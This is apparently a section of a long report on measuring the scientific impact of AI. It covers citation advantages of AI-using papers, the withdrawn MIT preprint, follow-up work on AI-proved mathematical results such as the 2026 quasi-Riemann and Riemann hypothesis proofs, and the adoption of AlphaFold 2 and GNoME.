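Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, used a looser definition. They studied 12.8 million papers outside computer science, from 360 institutions with a sustained record in AI, and asked whether each paper cited at least one work that the OpenAlex database classes as AI. A philosopher who cites an AI paper in order to attack it would count. Papers with such a reference had about 6.5% more citations within five years, after controls that included the first author's h-index. (An author has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each.)

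The share of a paper's references that were to AI papers mattered more than whether it had any. A paper whose share was 10 percentage points higher had about 7% more citations. The benefit shrank as the share rose, and the fitted curve peaked when a little over half of the references were to AI papers.

The citation advantage varied by field and was negative in some. In sociology and philosophy, papers with any AI reference were cited more than those with none. In economics and materials science, papers with a larger share of AI references were cited less. Engineering showed both patterns, so engineers seem to reward a connection to AI but not a paper that is mostly about AI. Tan and colleagues suggest that fields differ in what they accept as a legitimate contribution. If so, comparing citations of AI-assisted papers across fields would partly measure how welcome AI is in each field.

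### AI in the writing

None of these studies was designed to detect scientists who use a language model only to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for such use in the wording of abstracts. They had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared the word frequencies of the two versions, and flagged later abstracts that resembled the rewritten ones. Authors' output on arXiv rose by 36.2% after their first flagged paper, relative to similar authors with no flagged papers. The rise was 52.9% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

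The timing may inflate these figures. An author counts as an adopter only by posting a paper, so adoption tends to coincide with a productive period, a problem the researchers acknowledge. But even a smaller rise could add to adopters' total citation counts.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated writing still indicates good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for about 7,200 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern. Publication is a crude measure of quality, and the data end in June 2024, so they cover only models much weaker than today's. Better models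 would presumably make polished writing even less informative, though. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would help researchers who are already famous.

It is unclear whether AI-assisted writing affects a paper's own citations. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found no consistent advantage or disadvantage when it compared papers over the same length of time. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) found that AI-assisted papers had more citations in their first year, after controlling for author, discipline and journal. But the unadjusted gap in its sample of Nature Portfolio journals was only 2.19 citations against 2.09, which was not statistically significant. Readers often can't tell that a language model helped with the text, so hype can have little effect on this comparison,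 though it could have much more on citations of papers whose titles mention a neural network.

### How much of the advantage is hype

In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) call the citation advantage of works that use AI methods "unwarranted". In their collection of 227 million works, those that used AI methods were more likely to be cited within three years in nearly every field. These works were also more likely to be retracted in every field of the social sciences and humanities and in almost all health fields. In dentistry, for instance, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 works that used AI and 0.44 of every 1,000 that didn't.

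"Unwarranted" is too strong for this evidence. The study did not measure the quality of the papers, and retractions are too rare to reveal much about a typical paper. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI works had the highest retraction rate in only four of 17 fields. The study's discussion is more careful, stating that it is not fully clear that the gap is justified. Establishing that would require ruling out the other explanations, and the studies differ in how far they do so.

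| Comparison | Citation advantage | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, all papers | 98.7% more citations a year | Time since publication |
| Hao and colleagues, matched scientists | 24.45% more citations a year by the tenth year of a career | Citations in the first three years of the career |
| *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* | 8.9 points more likely to be in the top tenth after three years | Broad field, year, length of reference list, journal or conference, numbers of authors, institutions and countries |
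| Tan and colleagues | 6.5% more citations within five years | Field, year, document type, length of reference list, team size, number of institutions, first author's h-index |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | More likely to have at least one citation within three years | Publication type, year, language |

Much of the raw gap seems to arise because stronger scientists are more likely to take up AI. Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations a year. That is far below the 384% implied by the figure of 4.84, although the two comparisons cover different people and career stages. The AI users also published 9.61% more papers that year than non-users with similar early output, so their citation advantage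 per paper was roughly 14%.

Some selection bias probably remains after this matching. Two scientists with equal citations in their third year may differ in their supervisors, funding or ambition, and the more ambitious one may be more likely to use AI. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the advantage.

The evidence on famous laboratories is mixed. Tan and colleagues split their papers into four groups by how strong the first author's institution was in AI. In all four groups, papers with a larger share of AI references tended to have more citations. This effect was largest in the second-weakest group, so the advantage isn't limited to leading institutions. But having any AI references at all was associated with about 5% more citations in the strongest group and almost no increase in the weakest. Readers may give prestigious institutions credit for a passing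 connection to AI, or those institutions may choose their AI references better. A stricter test would compare papers from the same laboratory, with and without AI.

Fashionable topics are harder to rule out as an explanation. Hao and colleagues divided their papers into 1,883 topics and found almost no correlation between how common AI was in a topic and how well cited its other papers were. AI users therefore don't seem to have picked topics that were already highly cited. But AI itself can be fashionable, so the team also looked at nanotechnology, which boomed from the 1990s. Papers with "nano" in the title eventually fell back to the same citation level as other papers, while AI papers stayed ahead for decades.

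That counts against a short-lived fad, but growth in the use of AI could produce the same pattern. The share of papers that use AI rose more than tenfold in every discipline between 1980 and 2025, so an old AI paper has had a growing pool of papers that could cite it. Hao and colleagues point out that AI papers get more of their citations from papers that don't use AI than from ones that do, but this is weak reassurance because more than 99% of the papers in their data don't use AI.

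None of these studies controls for press coverage. Doing so would be hard, because journalists may cover important papers as well as fashionable ones.

The way researchers detect AI use also makes hype difficult to separate from merit. When Castro-Torres and colleagues searched the full text of articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found AI methods in 7.6% of them, but the abstracts revealed only 2.1%. A study that relies on abstracts therefore mostly compares papers that advertise their use of AI with a group that includes many papers that use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. A direct test would compare these two kinds of AI papers. If AI helps because it improves the research, both kinds should have more citations than papers without AI, but if the label is what attracts readers, only the papers that advertise AI should.

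*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* provides weak evidence that the "AI" label doesn't explain the whole citation advantage. After three years, the advantage was larger for papers that adapted an AI model to their own problem (12 points) than for papers that applied an existing model (7.5 points), although both could put "AI" in the title. But adapting a model takes more skill, so selection could again explain the difference.

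Unlike citation records, an experiment can separate a paper's popularity from its content. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) had communities of AI agents choose among 114 papers. The experimenters split 20 of the papers at random into two sets of ten and gave each set a head start of five selections in a different community. Agents chose these papers 60% of the time when they had the head start and 14.45% of the time when they didn't. The content was identical, so the early popularity must have caused the difference. People may be less suggestible than these agents, but Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey found that citation counts affect human judgements too.

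In the careful comparisons, papers that use AI get very roughly 5% to 25% more citations than other papers, but none of the comparisons can separate the effect of usefulness from that of hype. AI-generated results will carry the most conspicuous AI label, so if they get 15% more citations than ordinary papers, the label alone could explain the difference. AI-assisted papers on the same topics would be a better comparison group.

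### A case of uptake before checking

In late 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint titled *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). The student claimed to have measured the effects of introducing an AI tool at a large, unnamed materials science laboratory. No journal had published the preprint, but according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited it, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

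Ha (2025), in *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*, reports that a computer scientist from outside MIT raised doubts about the paper in January 2025, which led to an internal review. On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research and had asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. It gave few details, citing student privacy. In a passage reprinted by the news site Slashdot, MIT said it was going public because the paper, though unpublished, was influencing discussions and projections about AI's effects on science. The arXiv administrators withdrew the paper on 20 May.

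The paper had a fashionable subject, came from a famous university and had prominent supporters. Academics cited it, and institutions that advise on policy also took it up. A central bank can cite a preprint in a report without testing its claim, whereas a shipyard that uses a bad coating will discover the problem when its steel rusts. The laboratory was also anonymous, so outside readers couldn't easily ask it whether the data were real.

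## Follow-up work on mathematical results proved by AI

In most sciences, researchers may ignore a result because they doubt it. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can determine whether a proof is correct, so researchers mostly have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. By December 2026, there were hundreds of AI-generated theorems to judge in this way.

### Solutions that already existed

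In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the online database of Erdős problems, objected. The database listed a problem as open if Bloom knew of no paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. The search was useful because it corrected the database, but it produced no new mathematics.

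*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind's study of 700 conjectures from the same database, ended with five apparently new solutions and eight that had already been published. Specialists reached a definite verdict on 200 candidate solutions that had passed the system's own checker. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and another 50 technically correct but based on a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, only the five apparently new solutions counted as both relevant and new, or one candidate in 40. The study also concluded that the problems it resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. This casts doubt on the significance of such solutions as well as their novelty, since a problem nobody has tried may be one that nobody needs solved.

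Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that later AI-credited solutions to Erdős problems were similarly mixed. The system made progress by itself in some cases and helped by identifying earlier research in others.

### Matrix multiplication

Whether a result is new can also depend on what it is for. The search for faster ways to multiply matrices is an example, and it has one of the longest records of people building on AI-generated mathematics.

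The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method for 2×2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, it reduces the 4×4 count to 7 × 7 = 49. In October 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a system that looks for such methods by treating the search as a game, reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. AlphaTensor also lowered the modulo 2 record for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96.

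Within about a week of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a way to multiply 5×5 matrices with 95 multiplications. They started from AlphaTensor's method and transformed it until they could remove one multiplication. Their independent follow-up built directly on the AI's result and replaced it as the record.

In May 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has language models rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind presented this as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting, but Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs 48, and Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that needs only 46. These older methods rely on $ab = ba$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they can't be used to multiply huge matrices by splitting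 them into blocks and applying the method to the blocks repeatedly, which is the main use of such methods. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, so it was a new result for large matrices, even though Waksman's needs fewer multiplications for small matrices of ordinary numbers. About a month later Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

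### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, of which three manuscripts were withdrawn the next day, leaving 719. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Only ten came with the prompts OpenAI had used.

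When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed across the whole collection that the statements proved in Lean matched the original problems. For a famous problem this is usually easy to check, because the definitions are already in Lean's main library and the statement is short. It takes more work for a problem that needs pages of new definitions.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised others to patch proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. Leech and colleagues count 14 of these revisions, while Visser (2026), in *Primes between 8th powers?*, counts 12 as of 14 October. On either count, OpenAI had corrected or withdrawn fewer than 3% of the manuscripts by mid-October.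 That figure is not an error rate, because it depends on how many of the manuscripts anyone had read.

### One result and its followers

The most discussed result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge, which narrowed further up the strip. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians call this type of result a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

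Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the same release that cite this one. These citations don't count as uptake, because the producer of the result also produced them. No outside reader had to find the result, understand it and decide that it was worth months of work, whereas OpenAI's model could write another paper with about three hours of computing. Mistakes can also spread between papers in a release when one relies on another. The sign error behind the three withdrawals was in one manuscript, and the other two were withdrawn because they used its construction. The citations can still help referees decide what to check first. OpenAI's 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, for example, depends on two other new results in the collection, so a referee might start with those.

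Outside papers began to appear within a day. Visser lists Shiva Kintali's attempt at a simpler proof, dated 7 October, which reaches the weaker bound of 47/48. A paper by Andrew Fiori and Mikko Jaskari, dated 8 October, turns the 7/8 bound into explicit estimates for counting primes.

The follow-up that Leech and colleagues pointed to came from Baiying Liu, whose first version is also dated 8 October. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, retuned OpenAI's proof. One of its parameters, $\ell$, measures the total length of certain sums over primes, and the bound $B$ depends on it:

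$$B = \frac{11}{12} - \frac{\ell}{4}$$

OpenAI chose $\ell = 1/6$, which gives a bound of 7/8. A larger $\ell$ gives a better bound, until the error terms become too large for the argument to work. Liu noticed that $\ell$ could be raised by 1/10,000, which lowers the bound from 0.875 to 0.874975. Adjusting two more parameters lowers it to about 0.874957. Liu also proved that no choice of parameters gives a better bound within the same system of estimates.

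In *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, Xu and Sang (2026) lowered the bound further, to 0.8748867, by averaging a quantity over a group of cases where the earlier argument had bounded it at each point separately. They took OpenAI's intermediate results as assumptions. The improvement from 0.875 to 0.8748867 covers only about 0.03% of the distance to the Riemann hypothesis at 1/2. Still, both papers required working with the proof's internal steps. Liu then extended the method to other number systems in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke $L$-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

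Other authors needed only the statement of the result. Visser showed that if the 7/8 bound holds, there is a prime between $n^8$ and $(n+1)^8$ for every positive whole number $n$. The best earlier result that covered every $n$ was for 86th powers. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) used the strip to put an upper bound on this constant, which measures how far the Riemann hypothesis could be from true. Its author reports not having examined OpenAI's proof or the Lean version. Papers like these are evidence that the result is useful, but not that it is correct.

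*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb{Q}(i)$* (Ji, 2026), published in November, gives a different proof, intended to be shorter and more readable. Its bound of 599/600 is far weaker than OpenAI's, so the paper is a sign that people were interested in the argument itself, not only in having the strongest theorem.

At least nine outside papers had built on the strip by the end of November, including a third paper by Liu, on a further refinement. That is a lot for a result less than two months old. However, follow-up has traditionally been strong evidence of a result's value because it takes a lot of work, and it may now be taking less. In the acknowledgements, Liu credits OpenAI's Codex with helping to draft the paper and search for better bounds, and Anthropic's Claude with auditing it. An author who spent two days on a paper loses little if the original result turns out to be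 unimportant. An evaluator would learn more from what each paper did with the strip than from how many there are.

### Overtaken after 45 days

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. Anyone who needs to know where the zeros of the zeta function are can now cite a theorem that puts them all on the centre line. OpenAI had released the 7/8 bound 45 days earlier. Liu had improved on it within about two days, but none of the follow-up papers had brought it much below 7/8.

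The stronger theorem affected the follow-up papers differently.

| Follow-up | What it added | After the Riemann hypothesis proof |
|---|---|---|
| Liu; Xu and Sang | Slightly better bounds | Overtaken for the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider family they also treat |
| *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke $L$-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* | Zero-free regions for other number systems | Overtaken only in part |
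| Visser | Primes between eighth powers | Overtaken, since the Riemann hypothesis gives primes between cubes |
| *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* | An upper limit of 0.13963 | Overtaken, since the constant is now known to be exactly 0 |
| Ji | A shorter proof of a weaker bound | The bound is overtaken, but the argument may still interest readers |

The wider family in the first row consists of Hecke L-functions over the number system $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$, which contains the square root of −3. Most of them are not Dirichlet L-functions, so Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover them. An extension of the theorem followed within nine days. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites a paper dated 29 November in which the company Axiom Math treats zeta functions of totally real number fields. $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$ is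 not totally real, so OpenAI's manuscript and its successors are still useful for these functions, though at the current pace further extensions may soon change that.

In Wang and colleagues' model of citation growth, a paper's novelty fades smoothly, but the strip lost most of its novelty in a day. Its two-year citation count, due in October 2028, will cover a month and a half in which the strip was close to the best result known and more than 22 months in which it wasn't. If Alpöge's proof had come in 2031 instead, the same 199-page manuscript might have collected hundreds of citations from people who needed a zero-free region. A long citation window would therefore mostly measure how soon a competing result appeared, even though it is normally the cautious choice.

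Evaluators could deal with this by recording when a stronger result appeared and counting uptake only until then. They would also have to check whether the earlier result helped produce the later one, and give it some credit if it did. There is no sign that it did here. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge's note describes an attempt to transfer Stepanov's method, a technique from a neighbouring area of number theory. OpenAI's proof compares two descriptions of a sum built from cubic theta functions.

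The Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space it takes to turn a needle in every direction, is another case. The release of 6 October included proofs of the conjecture in three and four dimensions, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to both. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The company had superseded its own results in 20 days, before most specialists could have finished reading them. A laboratory whose models improve every few months will presumably do this often. Its citation record could then look poor because later work kept replacing earlier work, even if every result was important when it appeared.

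### Follow-up without understanding

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also attracted immediate follow-up, most of it unusual. Alpöge released four pages of explanation and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

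Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes about the history of proof, reports that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and the two organisations behind Lean and its main library had certified both the statement and the proof. A rewritten version of 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original, appeared on 25 November. Others wrote a 265-page guide to the argument, though the guide leaves 13 of the hypotheses it needs unproved. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) adds an independent build and an audit of the dependencies between parts of the archive.

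By the definition used here, all of this is independent follow-up if the people involved had no stake in Claude. But most of it showed that the result was correct or presented existing evidence of this in a new form. Fukui points out that mathematicians had not yet read and absorbed the argument. A count of follow-up papers would therefore combine work by people who use the theorem, people who check it and people who are trying to find out why it is true. Only the last group can say whether the proof contains ideas that would work elsewhere.

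### How mathematicians judge a result

When mathematicians discuss a result's significance, they tend to mention its consequences, its methods and how much it explains, and the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis fares very differently on each. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł calls the result's implications "staggering", because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Another number theorist, Alexander Dunn, calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It introduced no new concepts, which surprised mathematicians who had expected that a proof would need them.

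That difference matters once someone proves a stronger theorem. The Riemann hypothesis implies everything the strip does, so papers no longer need to cite the strip for its consequences. A new method would have kept its value because people could still use it on other problems. Future citations of the strip are therefore most likely to be for its combination of old ideas, which Liu has already applied to other number systems.

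*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) argues that definitions, examples, simplifications and explanations can be worth more than solving a problem somebody else posed. Sometimes the real advance is a framework in which the problem no longer arises. Guo also proposes subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce before giving a human author credit. This rule is meant for people's contributions and would make no sense for a theorem, which is as useful to its readers whoever proved it.

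Working mathematicians had mixed views after the October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams writes that the goal must always be human understanding, and that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. Roman Sauer describes a trick from a paper Sauer wrote with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert had extended. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be both used it. Sauer could see the connection immediately because the trick was Sauer's own. The connection would show up in citation counts only after someone else learned the trick from OpenAI's papers and used it, perhaps years later.

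Student organisers at the California Institute of Technology had planned a 40-hour contest in which 100 teams would use AI to solve open problems. After about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, the organisers and some of their critics agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead, including one whose existing proof fills more than 250 pages. New proofs of known theorems would not usually count as new results, but both groups evidently thought better explanations were worth having.

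However, in interviews by Christian Greiffenhagen that Fukui cites, editors of leading mathematics journals describe judging a paper's importance first, from quick opinions, and checking its correctness later and slowly. Lean can do much of the checking, but editors would still rely on quick opinions about importance, which may well depend on how famous the problem is.

### Too few readers

At least nine outside papers have built on the strip, but most of the other 371 problems in the release have received far less attention. This may be because the results aren't important or because there are too few people to read them.

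The second explanation is better supported for now. If one specialist needed a month for each of the 372 problems, reading them all would take 31 years. A month each may be too little. Henry Wilton, who named three group theory results of personal interest and mentioned at least ten more, expected that checking and digesting them would take months. Competition for readers also varies by field. Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory part of the list and found almost all the major open problems in the field, so those proofs compete for the same small set of readers. The strip had no comparable rival in its part of number theory. If a solution to a group theory problem gets two follow-up papers and the strip gets nine, the difference may come from the number of proofs competing for readers.

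Long proofs have always been slow to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work the referees were, according to Fukui, "99% certain", and the main paper appeared in 2005. A journal returned Fukui's own manuscript on magic squares without a full review, partly because few number theorists would agree to look for a mistake in it. Readers don't have to look for mistakes in a machine-checked proof, but somebody still has to work out what the proof does.

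Bad writing makes the shortage worse. Visser considers most of the October manuscripts unreadable and thinks a journal would reject them without review. After a cursory look, Wilton found the quality very uneven, and he argues that bypassing journals makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest the results.

Some mathematicians may also avoid OpenAI's results on principle. The Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026) describes a statement in which a volunteer association of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and called the simultaneous publication of more than 700 documents a display of power. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted the statement. If some group theorists follow that advice, OpenAI's theorems will get fewer citations for reasons unrelated to their content.

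The reply is that what people choose to read is informative because readers are always scarce. When the strip appeared, experts set aside other work. Less than two weeks later, *Quanta Magazine* reported that human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, and his 2002 and 2003 preprints were hard to follow, but teams of mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in the details. On this view, a theorem that attracts no similar effort is not much needed.

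I would accept that reply only for extreme cases. It explains why a result as famous as the strip finds readers, but most of them chose it because of the problem's name, before anyone had judged the proof. A dull solution to a famous problem will attract more attention than an ingenious solution to an obscure one. The reply also assumes that people have had time to choose. Two months after the release, a theorem may be ignored only because people haven't got to it yet. The comparison becomes fairer if evaluators wait a few years and compare results from the same specialty, with proofs of similar length and readability.

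OpenAI has begun to do something about the shortage. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reported that the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand three new discoveries. This should bring more readers to good results, but it also makes later follow-up harder to interpret, because a result may gain readers when its producer pays for a workshop on it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had already cited further work inspired by its model's disproof, announced in May, of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. Anyone using such papers as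 evidence of significance will need to know which of them the company funded.

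## Adoption of AI results in laboratories and software

A laboratory that adopts a result usually risks more than an author who cites it, which is why adoption should be the better evidence. How much better depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose a potential adopter thinks a result will work with probability $p$. Trying it costs $c$, success brings a benefit $B$, and failure causes a further loss $L$. Adoption is worthwhile if $pB-(1-p)L>c$, which rearranges to

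$$p>\frac{c+L}{B+L}$$

For a programmer who can test a new function by changing one line of code, $c$ and $L$ might both be 1 and $B$ might be 100. The threshold is then 2/101, so the function is worth trying even if it has only a 2% chance of working. For a hospital considering a new drug, $c$ might be 20, $L$ 60 and $B$ 100, so the drug would need a chance of working above 80/160, or 50%. When a result is easy to try, a decision to try it is weak evidence of its value, and continued use a year later is stronger evidence.

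### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2's adoption is as well documented as that of any AI system in science. Google DeepMind released the program in 2021, and a free database now holds its predictions of more than 200 million protein structures. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but determining that shape by experiment takes months to years and costs around $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*.

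Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, evaluated AlphaFold 2 for the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. They traced citations outwards from the three core papers on the program and its database. Nearly 41,000 papers were linked directly to the core papers, and about 640,000 were linked indirectly. About 68% of the directly linked papers cited AlphaFold 2 for its method, not only as background.

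Papers that build on any major advance probably do better than average, so comparing them with average papers would overstate AlphaFold 2's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson therefore chose three more groups of recent, highly cited advances with a similar mix of method and background citations. These were other AI programs for predicting protein structures, prediction methods without AI, and other advances in structural biology. They compared AlphaFold 2 and all three groups with ordinary structural biology. When comparing individual researchers, they also matched people who had similar records before taking up the new method.

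Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimentally determined structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline, a larger increase than for any of the other advances. The structures also tended to be less like known ones, although their resolution was lower. The higher submission rate is fairly strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 is useful, because it can't do the experiments, and a laboratory has to spend its own time and money to get a structure into the archive.

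Research and researchers building on AlphaFold 2 were between 22.6% and 34.2% more likely to be cited by a patent, which is similar to other frontier developments, according to the evaluation. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers and laboratories that built on it saw no detectable increase.

All of these figures identify adopters by their citations. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that a citation indicates exposure to a technology and probably overstates day-to-day use. Patent data understate use because they miss applications that companies keep secret. The evaluation also can't rule out that stronger researchers took up AlphaFold 2 sooner.

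Google DeepMind (2025) dropped some of this caution when it reported that researchers "using" AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel structures. The evaluation had counted researchers who cited AlphaFold 2, and it measured novelty separately. Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, though the Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the method and the report.

Hill and Stein looked at the total number of experimental structures instead of comparing adopters with other researchers, and found that the rate of new structures had hardly changed since 2021. This is compatible with a 45% increase among adopters. Adopters may have taken microscope time and funding from people who would otherwise have produced structures. Adopters may also have been on course to produce more structures without AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite an earlier study in which highly productive structural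 biologists were more likely to adopt it.

In X-ray crystallography, the pattern that a crystal produces lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein, so researchers often start from a template, the known structure of a similar protein. An AlphaFold prediction can serve as the template instead. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of a study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that for proteins with no similar solved structure, the probability of using a template rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study period, more than half of these structures relied on a template derived from AlphaFold. This kind of adoption is unusually informative because researchers test the prediction as they use it, and a badly wrong template usually won't fit the experimental data.

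Hill and Stein's other comparison comes closer to measuring the value of the predictions themselves. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. A prediction added little for those, but for the other 92% it was the first structural information of any kind. Research on the second group increased by 15% to 40% relative to the first, as expected if the predictions were useful. Papers about the newly predicted proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

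Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They counted published experiments that test whether a small molecule binds to a given protein, and the count did not rise for the newly predicted proteins over three years. The data are noisy, and drug companies often don't publish such experiments. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the patent figures as evidence that new medicines are coming.

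Most of this evidence shows that researchers adopted an AI tool, not an AI-generated result. AlphaFold 2's predictions are closer to AI-generated results, but there are more than 200 million of them, and probably no one has looked at most of them. Andrea Pauli, a biochemist in Vienna whose team found a protein that sperm need to fertilise an egg, uses AlphaFold 2 "for every project", according to Fortune (2025). This is excellent evidence that the program is useful, but it isn't evidence for any particular prediction that Pauli's team hasn't looked at.

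### Lists of materials

A prediction about a protein concerns something that already exists, but a proposed material may be impossible to make or have no use once made. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures found with GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a compound is stable. DeepMind classed about 381,000 of them as the most stable, meaning that they should not break down into a mixture of other known compounds.

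*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted. This supports GNoME's accuracy but doesn't show adoption, because those chemists chose their targets without GNoME. Any later count of GNoME compounds that chemists have made will have the same problem, since some of the 381,000 entries will coincide with compounds that chemists wanted anyway. An evaluator therefore needs to know why each chemist chose the target.

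Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined GNoME's list of compounds and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Some were trivial variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the proposed compounds "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated function.

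The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that in 17 days its robots had made 41 of the 58 new compounds they attempted. Software planned the recipes and judged from X-ray patterns whether each attempt had worked.

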